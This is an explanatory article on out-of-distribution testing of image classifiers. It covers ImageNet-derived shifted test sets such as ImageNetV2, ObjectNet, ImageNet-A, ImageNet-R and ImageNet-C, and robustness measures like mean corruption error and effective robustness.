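# Out-of-distribution evaluation of image classifiers and the case for testing on new tasks

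## Distributions, tasks and the standard test set

An image classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "beagle" or "fire truck". Researchers usually test it on held-out images collected in the same way as the training images, which makes the test images in-distribution (ID). Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation uses images collected differently, for example with other cameras, in another decade, or from drawings instead of photographs. Both terms are relative to a particular training set, so a pencil sketch of a beagle can be out-of-distribution for one model and in-distribution for another.

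Most modern classifiers are neural networks. The network converts the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer combines the features into one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The classifier can only choose among the classes it was given, so a network with the two classes "cat" and "dog" may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. Flagging such unfamiliar inputs is called OOD detection, and it is a different problem from classifying unfamiliar images correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction at the outset.

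The usual training set is a part of ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million hand-labelled photographs organised by the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest that made ImageNet famous. From 2012 the contest used 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers sent the class names to several image search engines, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five labelling errors. The classes include 120 dog breeds, because in 2012 the organisers replaced 90 other categories with breeds to test finer distinctions.

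Every group in the contest had the same training images and was scored against the same hidden test labels. The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the organisers then retired the classification track. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. Top-1 accuracy, the stricter and now more common measure, counts only the best guess.

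### From a test score to an expected error

A figure like 2.25% describes one set of photographs. It is interesting only if it also holds roughly for other photographs of the same sort, and statistics gives the conditions under which it does.

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x_i$ for a test image and $y_i$ for its correct label, and let the loss $\ell$ be a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The empirical error is the average loss over the $n$ images of the test set:

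$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

In classification the loss is normally 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The empirical error is then just the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is one minus that share. The expected error is the average loss over the whole distribution $P(X,Y)$ that the test images come from, where $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of meeting image $X$ together with label $Y$:

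$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

Nobody can compute $R(f)$ for real photographs because $P$ is unknown, so the holdout method estimates $R(f)$ from the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the test data are independent of the model, the test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them.

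Each test image is like a toss of a biased coin, so the standard error of the measured error rate is $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$, where $R$ is the model's true error rate and $n$ is the number of images. This is largest when the model is wrong half the time. With 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point either way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure for a test set of that size. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the interval extends less than half a point either way. But each class has only 50 validation images, so the uncertainty for a single class, such as whippets, can be up to 14 points, which can make the test set nearly useless for comparing two models on that class.

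Everyday practice weakens the independence between a model and its test set. A researcher who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has partly selected for luck. Keeping the labels of the official ImageNet test set secret limits this, but as Recht and colleagues point out, most papers developed and tested their models on the public validation images. Papers often call these 50,000 images "the ImageNet test set".

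*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the theoretical error from reusing a test set. If researchers choose $k$ models without regard to the test data, the estimates for all of them are off by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If they choose adaptively, letting earlier test scores guide later choices, the bias can grow to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constant factors, these are roughly one and fourteen percentage points. The theory therefore implied that access to test sets should be restricted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, practitioners instead put them on the internet for everyone to use, and the benchmarks still worked. Adaptive reuse weakens the guarantee but does not necessarily destroy it. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that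 some dependence between model and test data is tolerable, though it requires wider error bounds and larger samples.

The requirement of a single distribution applies to the test images and the population about which someone wants to draw a conclusion, not to the training images. A score on 10,000 randomly drawn pencil sketches is therefore a sound estimate of the expected error on sketches of that kind, whatever the model was trained on. This reasoning does not justify using a score on photographs to predict the error on sketches, still less to draw conclusions about "image classification" in general. For that broader inference, Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from psychological testing called validity theory.

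### Same classes, different images

Distribution shift means that training and test data follow different distributions, $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$. The joint distribution factors as $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X)$, where $P(X)$ describes which images appear and how often, and $P(Y|X)$ describes which label is correct for a given image. Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same.

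Suppose a classifier has learned to name the 120 breeds from ImageNet photographs. Someone then collects more dog pictures with the same search queries, from the same years, and has them labelled under the same instructions. If the copy is faithful, the new pictures are another sample from the same distribution. The classifier's expected error is unchanged, and its score should move by no more than the sampling error above.

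The new pictures might instead show dogs in unusual circumstances. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with training images of dogs in front of grass and a test image of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The raincoat and background don't change the animal's species or breed, but such images were rare or absent in training. The classifier may fail on the test image because of a spurious correlation, a link between an image feature and the label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if most of the greyhounds in the training set stand on a racetrack, the classifier may rely on the track and fail to recognize a greyhound in a living room.

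Sometimes $P(Y|X)$ changes too. Tamang and colleagues call this semantic shift and give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier shown a fox, for which neither label is right. $P(Y|X)$ can also change less visibly, such as when a second team of labellers distinguishes two similar breeds slightly differently. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues count most of the robustness test sets for ImageNet models as covariate shifts. They make an exception for ObjectNet, a collection of objects in odd poses and cluttered scenes, because the correct label is hard to determine when a picture contains so many things.

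In practice, "in-distribution" has to mean drawn in the same way as the training data, as nearly as possible. Researchers treat the ImageNet validation images as in-distribution even though the class frequencies differ: the training set has between 732 and 1,300 images per class, and the validation set has exactly 50. Even careful copying of the procedure may not reproduce the distribution. Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set from its documentation and saw accuracy fall by 11 to 14 points.

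### Same images, different question

The question can also change while the dog photographs stay the same. If a model must now decide whether each dog is sitting, standing or lying down, $P(X)$ is unchanged, but the possible answers and the rule for choosing the right one are new. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) defines a domain as a space of inputs together with the distribution $P(X)$ over it, and a task as a set of labels together with a decision function that a model has to learn from data. Either can change without the other, and asking about the posture of dogs in pencil sketches would change both.

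The breed classifier can give an answer, right or wrong, for a dog in a raincoat. It cannot answer the posture question until someone adapts it, because none of its 120 outputs means "sitting". Djolonga and colleagues describe a similar difference between research settings. In studies of distribution shift, the model must handle new data without any adaptation. In transfer learning, where a model carries over what it learned to another task, the gap is typically larger, but the model gets some examples from the new task.

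Strictly defined, a new (or unseen) task is one that the developers did not use to train the model or to choose between versions of it. The posture question therefore stops being new once a team uses it to choose between two models, even if the training data contained no posture labels.

Existing datasets differ in how clearly they represent a task. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, give SVHN (Street View House Numbers) as a clear case. It measures the reading of street numbers on the distribution of Google Street View photographs. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, assembled its more than 600,000 digits because Google already wanted house numbers for its maps, to locate addresses and to turn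 the Street View camera towards the right building. Accuracy on single digits mattered directly, since one wrong digit turns number 1600 into 1500.

CIFAR-10 is the opposite case. It contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include frogs, trucks and ships. Its distribution is fairly clear, since Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the images as a labelled subset of an older collection of 80 million tiny images. But Radford and colleagues find it unclear what "real" task the dataset measures. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, which learn to produce data, and it later became a classification benchmark.

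By the formal definition, CIFAR-10 has a task, which is to apply ten labels according to a rule. The complaint is that nobody outside research needs images sorted into those ten labels. Radford and colleagues conclude that when a model does well on such a dataset without training on it, the result is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar images than that it can do unfamiliar tasks. That seems right, although the difference is one of degree. ImageNet falls in between. Its organisers said the goal was to retrieve and annotate photographs, but they picked the classes for the first contest at random from those available and then removed the obscure ones.

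SVHN also contains a small distribution shift within one task. Besides 73,257 training digits and 26,032 test digits, it has 531,131 extra digits, which Netzer and colleagues collected with a stricter setting of their automatic digit finder. That setting let through fewer difficult cases, so the extra pictures are easier, but they have the same ten answers and the same rule as the rest.

### Using a trained model on another dataset

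There are three common ways to get answers from a trained model on a dataset other than the one it was made for.

Zero-shot classification uses the names or descriptions of the classes and no labelled examples from the target dataset. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet so that matching pairs have similar features. To sort dogs by breed, a user puts each breed name into a short phrase, and CLIP picks the phrase whose features are closest to those of the image. The word "boxer" alone could mean an athlete, and Radford and colleagues found that it helped to add that the label was a type of pet. Older work used "zero-shot" for recognising categories that were missing from training. Radford and colleagues extend the term to whole datasets, as a stand-in for unseen tasks. The training data may still have contained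 many similar pictures with similar captions, so a zero-shot test is not necessarily a test on a new task.

A linear probe needs labelled images from the target task. The researcher runs them through the unchanged model and trains only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the model's features for each class. Since the probe can reweight features but not create them, a low score suggests that the model never learned the relevant distinctions in a usable form. Radford and colleagues prefer probes for this reason.

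Fine-tuning continues to train the model's own weights, the numbers that determine its features, on the labelled target examples. It gives higher accuracy than a linear probe on most image datasets, but it can also repair weak features and so hide that they were weak.

Fine-tuning on labelled target examples also changes what counts as in-distribution. After a model is fine-tuned on the SVHN training digits, the SVHN test digits come from the same source as part of its training data. A high score then shows that the model can learn to read house numbers from labelled examples, but not that it could read them without any.

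## Test sets that keep the classes and change the images

Researchers usually test an ImageNet classifier under distribution shift by keeping its classes and changing the images, which lets them directly compare its accuracy on the original and changed test sets. Some of these test sets use natural shifts, meaning different but unmodified images, while others use synthetic shifts, which alter existing images with noise or blur, for example. Most of the well-known sets appeared around 2019 and 2020, and the large accuracy drops that made them famous were measured on models of that time.

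### Collecting the same test set twice

Recht and colleagues produced the mildest of these shifts when they built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 while trying to avoid any shift at all. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the same collection of tiny images, and two graduate students did the labelling that paid workers had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in roughly the same years, then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, to pick out the valid ones. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs, ten per class, is known as ImageNetV2.

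Every model did worse on the new images. Besides the 11 to 14 points they lost on ImageNet, models lost 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models kept almost the same order, and a straight line predicts the new ImageNet accuracy well from the old:

$$acc_{new} = 1.11 \cdot acc_{old} - 20.2\%$$

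By this formula, a model with 70% accuracy on the old test set gets 57.5% on the new one, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old set corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. The slope is steeper for CIFAR-10, at 1.69.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two measured errors into three parts. With $\hat{R}$ for the error on a test set and $R$ for the expected error on the distribution behind it:

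$$\hat{R}_{old} - \hat{R}_{new} = (\hat{R}_{old} - R_{old}) + (R_{old} - R_{new}) + (R_{new} - \hat{R}_{new})$$

The last bracketed term is ordinary sampling error, which is far too small to explain the drop in accuracy. With 10,000 new images, even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about two percentage points either way.

The first bracket measures overuse of the old test set. The slopes above 1 make overuse an unlikely explanation for most of the drop. If a decade of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the newest models should have gained the least on new ones, because they came after the most tuning. Instead, each point gained on the old test set came with more than a point on the new one, on average. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that overuse could still account for a drop of the same number of points in every model.

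That leaves the middle bracket, a real difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues suspected that the human filtering step caused it. Each candidate image has a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it shows the given class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new test set from the same Flickr pool, all with correct labels, and varied only how they used selection frequency to choose images. In their experiment, the original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

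| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Accept any image with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing the rule alone moved accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the best and worst of the tested convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. So models are very sensitive to how clearly a photograph shows its class. But it was still unclear why models lost 12 points on the matched version, which had a slightly higher selection frequency than the original images.

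Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this to the matching itself. They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but about half will land tails on the next flip.

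Selection frequencies are noisy in the same way, because each rested on about ten workers. The Flickr search results contained many doubtful pictures. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers accepted is therefore more likely to be a mediocre one that got lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same count. Engstrom and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which the true selection frequencies $s$ follow two bell-like curves, one for ImageNet and a lower one for the Flickr pool. The matched test set then follows a mixture of both:

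$$p_{new}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{ImageNet}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{Flickr}(s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers per image, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of the curves. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the new test set resembles the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9% with 40 workers but never reaches zero.

They then showed both test sets to 40 new workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so people found the new images harder to recognise as the labelled class. Reweighting the new images to correct for this shrank the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The 40-worker counts are still slightly noisy, and modelling the remaining noise statistically lowered the estimate to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. The 3.6-point estimate depends on the choice of curves,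 but a second method with different assumptions gave 4.6.

The remainder could come from some overuse after all, or from a small shift that selection frequency doesn't capture. Engstrom and colleagues point out another possible explanation: two groups of workers, years apart and perhaps with different standards, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones. The correction also weakens the argument against overuse a little. The slope becomes 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so newer models no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old.

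After the correction, ImageNetV2 looks like a fairly ordinary sample of somewhat less obvious photographs. Some later work, such as *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), lists it among the in-distribution test sets.

### Choosing by caption instead of by picture

If the human filter affects the replication this much, it must also have shaped ImageNet itself. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, tested this by building a version of ImageNet without anyone looking at the pictures. They started from LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with their accompanying text. They assigned an image to a class if its text contained one of the class's names and was similar enough to the class's dictionary definition. The second condition removes images whose text uses the name in another sense. For instance, "puma" is another name for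 the cougar, but on the web it usually refers to the brand.

The result, LAIONet, has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Models trained on ImageNet lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet when every class counted equally. They lost another 5 to 10 when common classes counted for more, partly because they did worse on common objects.

Shirali and Hardt attribute the drop to the greater variety of LAIONet's images. They measured how similar the images within each class are to one another, and in almost two-thirds of the classes the LAIONet images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's. Models also did worst in the classes where this difference was largest. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that a caption carries little information about what a picture looks like, so choosing images by caption leaves most of the natural variety in place, whereas a worker who sees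 the picture can favour a typical beagle in a typical pose.

ImageNetV2 gives some independent support, since its version with the lowest selection frequency was about as varied as LAIONet and the stricter versions looked more like ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt also took recovered Flickr captions for about a third of the ImageNet training images and found the LAION images with the most similar captions. In nearly 70% of the classes, those images were significantly more varied than the ImageNet originals. So the captions alone can't account for ImageNet's uniformity, although the recovered text may be incomplete.

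LAIONet may contain more wrong labels, since nobody checked them. Shirali and Hardt reply that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only 2% between the two datasets. CLIP's role in selecting the images weakens this evidence, because the makers of LAION had used it to discard images that didn't fit their text, and Shirali and Hardt used it again to compare text with definitions. When they replaced CLIP with another text model for the second step, the drop for ImageNet models was 10 to 15 points. The drop therefore doesn't depend on using CLIP for that step, but wrong labels could still cause some of it.

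### Household objects in unusual poses

Photographs from the web show what people want to share, so chairs stand upright and teapots sit on tables. To avoid this in *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had workers take new pictures in their own homes. A phone app showed each worker which object to use, which room to put it in, how to rotate it and where to photograph it from. The researchers chose these settings at random to break the usual links between objects and their surroundings. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

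On the shared classes, ImageNet models from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Much of this drop is due to the settings. For a ResNet-152, a widely used convolutional network, the accuracy gap between the best and worst settings was about 15 points for backgrounds, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations. When the team kept only the favourable settings, accuracy returned most of the way to its usual level.

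The size of the drop is less certain. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objected that many pictures contain several objects but have only one label, so a model that names the table under a labelled teapot gets no credit. Borji also found a few wrong labels, and objects that people can hardly recognise, such as a pet food container identifiable only from the writing on it. Some classes are easy to confuse, such as envelopes and letters.

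To measure the effect of clutter, Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the models only the contents of the box. The longer version of this work, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021), reports that accuracy rose 10 to 15 points above the original results. With Borji's own code the gain was 20 to 30 points, but from a lower starting point, possibly because that code left out some standard processing of the test images. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. Borji calculated that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if the full 30 points were added to the original results.

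However, besides correcting an unfair label, the box shows the model where the object is and removes most of the unusual background, which is one of the things ObjectNet was meant to test. The recovered points reflect this help as well as the corrected labels, so the single labels probably lowered accuracy by less than those points suggest.

ImageNet has the same labelling problem to a lesser degree. Its workers only judged whether an image contained one proposed class, without choosing between classes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) collected fuller annotations for 10,000 validation images and found that over a fifth contained objects from several classes. Top-1 accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower on those images, but the difference nearly vanished when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

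Models still picked the official label far more often than chance, even when most people would have named another object. For example, they answered "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, when people thought the main object was the military uniform. Learning such labeling conventions helps a model less on ObjectNet, where the label is the object the worker set out to photograph.

### Photographs that a model got wrong

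In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from photographs that a ResNet-50 network could not classify, rather than selecting images at random. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes from sites including Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% probability. They also limited how often the same mistake could appear, and finally chose clear, single-class images by hand.

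For dragonflies, the ImageNet-A team began with 81,413 pictures. The filter left 8,925, and the limit on repeated mistakes left 1,452, from which the team picked 80. The full dataset has 7,500 images. A DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, classified about 2% of them correctly. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the graduate students who built the dataset got roughly 90% on ImageNet-A.

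The 2% score shows that different networks share many of the same weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe networks that associate shovels with snow and hummingbirds with feeders, spurious correlations that ordinary test photographs tend to hide. But the score doesn't measure how often a classifier fails in practice, because the test contains about one in a thousand of the dragonfly pictures, and the team chose them from the misclassified ones.

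The filter also makes the relation between ImageNet accuracy and ImageNet-A accuracy nonlinear. The ResNet-50s used as filters score zero on ImageNet-A by construction, and weaker models score near zero because they tend to fail on the same images. Models that are clearly better than a ResNet-50 begin to get some of the images it missed right, and from there ImageNet-A accuracy rises steeply with ImageNet accuracy.

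A modest improvement in ordinary accuracy can therefore look like a large gain in robustness. This makes ImageNet-A poorly suited to measuring effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's standard accuracy predicts. It is also a poor way to compare two weak models, because both will score close to zero even if they differ in other ways.

### Drawings, toys and sculptures

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 "renditions" of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, such as cartoons, origami and tattoos. A cartoon of a lighthouse, for example, has the shape of a lighthouse but none of the texture of a photograph. Workers on the original ImageNet were told to reject paintings and drawings, so its training set contains few of them. To collect the renditions, the team searched mostly on Flickr for class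 names together with words like "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Workers filtered the results, and graduate students checked them again.

A ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet images of these 200 classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Using a larger network, ResNet-152, reduced the error on renditions to 58.7%, while pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced it only to 62.8%. Distorting the training images helped most. Combining two such methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, cut the error to 53.2% and left the error on ordinary images almost unchanged. This fits the idea that the networks relied too heavily on texture, since distorting the training images makes texture a less reliable clue.

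ImageNet-Sketch is a narrower test of the same kind. It consists of black-and-white drawings of all 1,000 classes, so it removes colour and most texture. The two sets overlap because Hendrycks and colleagues included drawings from ImageNet-Sketch in ImageNet-R, after removing mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a faulty "pirate ship" class. Good results on both are therefore not fully independent evidence.

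The early scores on these natural shifts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP, without training on labelled ImageNet examples, scored 77% on ImageNet-A, 89% on ImageNet-R and 72% on ObjectNet. Part of the improvement may come from having similar images in the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help on ImageNet-R, and noted that Instagram, unlike ImageNet, contains renditions.

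### Noise, blur and other measured damage

Photographs from a new source differ from the old ones in many ways at once. ImageNet-C avoids this by corrupting the ImageNet validation images. According to *RobustART* (2021), it uses 15 types of corruption from four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. Each corrupted image shows the same object and keeps the same label as its original, so any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption.

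Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hardest ones dominate. The usual summary therefore compares each model with AlexNet. If $E_{c,s}^{f}$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}^{AlexNet}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a model's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. A corruption error above 100 means the model does worse than AlexNet on that corruption (Basart, 2021, *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*).

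A related measure, the relative corruption error, first subtracts the error on undamaged images from each term, for both the model and AlexNet. It measures how much a model loses, whereas the ordinary version measures how badly it does in the end. The two can disagree, as these made-up error rates for fog show:

| Model | Error on clean images | Errors at severities 1 to 5 | Sum | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
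|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 55, 65, 75, 85, 90 | 370 | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 30% | 35, 42, 50, 58, 65 | 250 | 68 | 67 |
| Model B | 20% | 27, 35, 43, 50, 60 | 215 | 58 | 77 |

Model B's corruption error is 215/370, or 58%. The relative corruption error subtracts five times each model's clean error from its sum, which gives (215 − 100)/(370 − 220), or 77%. Model B makes fewer mistakes in fog than model A only because its clean error is lower, and fog raises its error more. If model B had an average corruption error of 70% on the other 14 corruptions, its mCE would be (58 + 14 × 70)/15, or about 69%.

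It is less clear how well a good mCE predicts performance on real photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on 1,000 naturally blurry pictures from Flickr and found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on real blur. Similarly, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix lowered mCE by more than 23 points, according to Basart, and also helped most on ImageNet-R. Both results concern texture and fine image detail, though, so they provide little evidence about objects in odd poses.

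Image generators can now make gradual changes that are harder to program than blur. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 kinds of shift, such as heavy snow, fog, or a painting or tattoo style. For each class and each shift, they trained a small add-on to the generator that controls the strength of the shift, so they could add more snow, for example, while keeping the object largely the same. The benchmark has 192,168 images, including unshifted ones and five strengths of each shift.

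In generated pictures, the object can disappear under the snow or turn into something else. An automatic filter removed most of these cases, and a check with human participants suggested that about 1% of the remaining images no longer showed the right class. The generator can also make unintended changes, because it learned snow from pictures in which snow appears in particular surroundings.

The ranking of more than 40 classifiers sometimes changed with the strength of the shift, which a test at a single strength would not have shown. One standard vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did better than the other models on a light painting style and worse on a heavy one.

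Accuracy also fell at different rates. It declined gradually with snow, but many models failed abruptly at a particular strength of the cartoon style. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may start to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. If so, some of the answers counted as errors are arguably also correct, the same problem Borji raised about ObjectNet.

Newer networks had lower relative corruption errors than AlexNet. With AlexNet set at 100, ResNet-152 scored 79, the standard vision transformer scored 93, and a transformer of similar size with a more modern training recipe scored 61. The newer designs still lost accuracy as the shifts grew stronger. The gap between the two transformers suggests that training can matter as much as architecture.

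### New places and new cameras

WILDS, a benchmark that Koh and colleagues published in 2020, collects examples of shifts that occur in real applications without anyone designing them, for images and other kinds of data. One example uses pictures from camera traps, which are automatic cameras that photograph passing animals. A model learns to name the species in pictures from some cameras and is then tested on pictures from cameras at other locations.

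A camera trap photographs the same scene repeatedly, so a classifier can learn spurious correlations between the local background and the animals common there. At a new location, those clues are gone, and the lighting and mix of species are different too. Test results from new locations are directly useful because a conservation team would face similar conditions after installing another camera. However, because several things change at once, it is harder to tell which change caused a given error.

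Hendrycks and colleagues tested such changes separately, using Google Street View pictures of shopfronts that a model had to sort into 20 types of business. The training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each test set changed only the year, the camera or the country. An earlier year or an older camera made little difference, but error rates roughly doubled in France, where the buildings and shop designs look noticeably different. None of the methods of distorting training images that the team tried helped much on the French images.

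## Separating robustness from accuracy

ResNet-152 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-50 on the renditions in ImageNet-R, but it also makes fewer on ordinary photographs, so it could simply be a better classifier overall. The same doubt arises whenever a new training method raises accuracy on a shifted test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) that higher accuracy on the standard test set was enough to explain many improvements that researchers had reported as robustness.

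### Effective and relative robustness

In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A gets 80% of the standard test images right and 75% of the shifted ones, while model B gets 90% and 76%. Model B is one point more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, compared with 5 for model A.

The size of the drop is not a fair measure either, because the normal drop depends on how accurate a model is. On ImageNetV2, for example, it is slightly smaller for better models. A fair comparison needs to know what accuracy under shift to expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues call this expected value the baseline, $\beta$, and define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as its distance from the baseline:

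$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

Here $acc_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $acc_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one. An ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero, however accurate it is.

To find the baseline, Taori and colleagues plotted many ordinary models by their two accuracies and fitted a line. A straight line through the raw percentages works badly near the ends of the scale. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 18%. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted the line after a logit transform:

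$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit of 50% is 0, the logit of 90% is about 2.2 and the logit of 99% is about 4.6. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%. After the transform, the accuracies of ordinary models lie close to a straight line, and converting a point on the line back to a percentage gives $\beta$.

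Suppose the baseline were $\text{logit}(\beta) = \text{logit}(acc_1) - 0.5$. This baseline is invented for illustration and does not come from any dataset. The two models would then score as follows:

| | Standard accuracy | Its logit | Logit minus 0.5 | Expected accuracy under shift | Actual accuracy under shift | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.89 | 71% | 75% | +4 points |
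| Model B | 90% | 2.20 | 1.70 | 85% | 76% | −9 points |

Both models could have positive effective robustness with a lower baseline. But model A has higher effective robustness than model B under any baseline that rises by more than one point between 80% and 90% standard accuracy, which every ordinary baseline does.

High effective robustness is no use if it comes from making a model worse. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model $f$ before the treatment:

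$$\tau(f') = acc_2(f') - acc_2(f)$$

If someone had produced model A by applying a robustness treatment to model B, effective robustness would have risen by about 13 points, but relative robustness would have been −1 point. The treated model would be slightly less accurate on shifted images and much less accurate on standard ones. A useful treatment has to raise both measures.

### What 204 ImageNet models showed

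Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard models (from AlexNet onwards), 86 that used some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. The researchers fitted the baseline to the standard models only.

Standard accuracy predicted accuracy under natural shift very well. A linear fit had an $r^2$ (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet and 0.95 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a set of single frames from videos. It was 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, another set of video frames, probably because its categories match ImageNet's poorly. ImageNet-A needed a line with a bend because of its filter.

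Most of the robustness treatments left models on the line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data, and even their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A network trained with the help of JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images, had 1.1, which reduced its accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. But another network trained on JFT-300M had −0.2, so a large dataset does not guarantee a gain.

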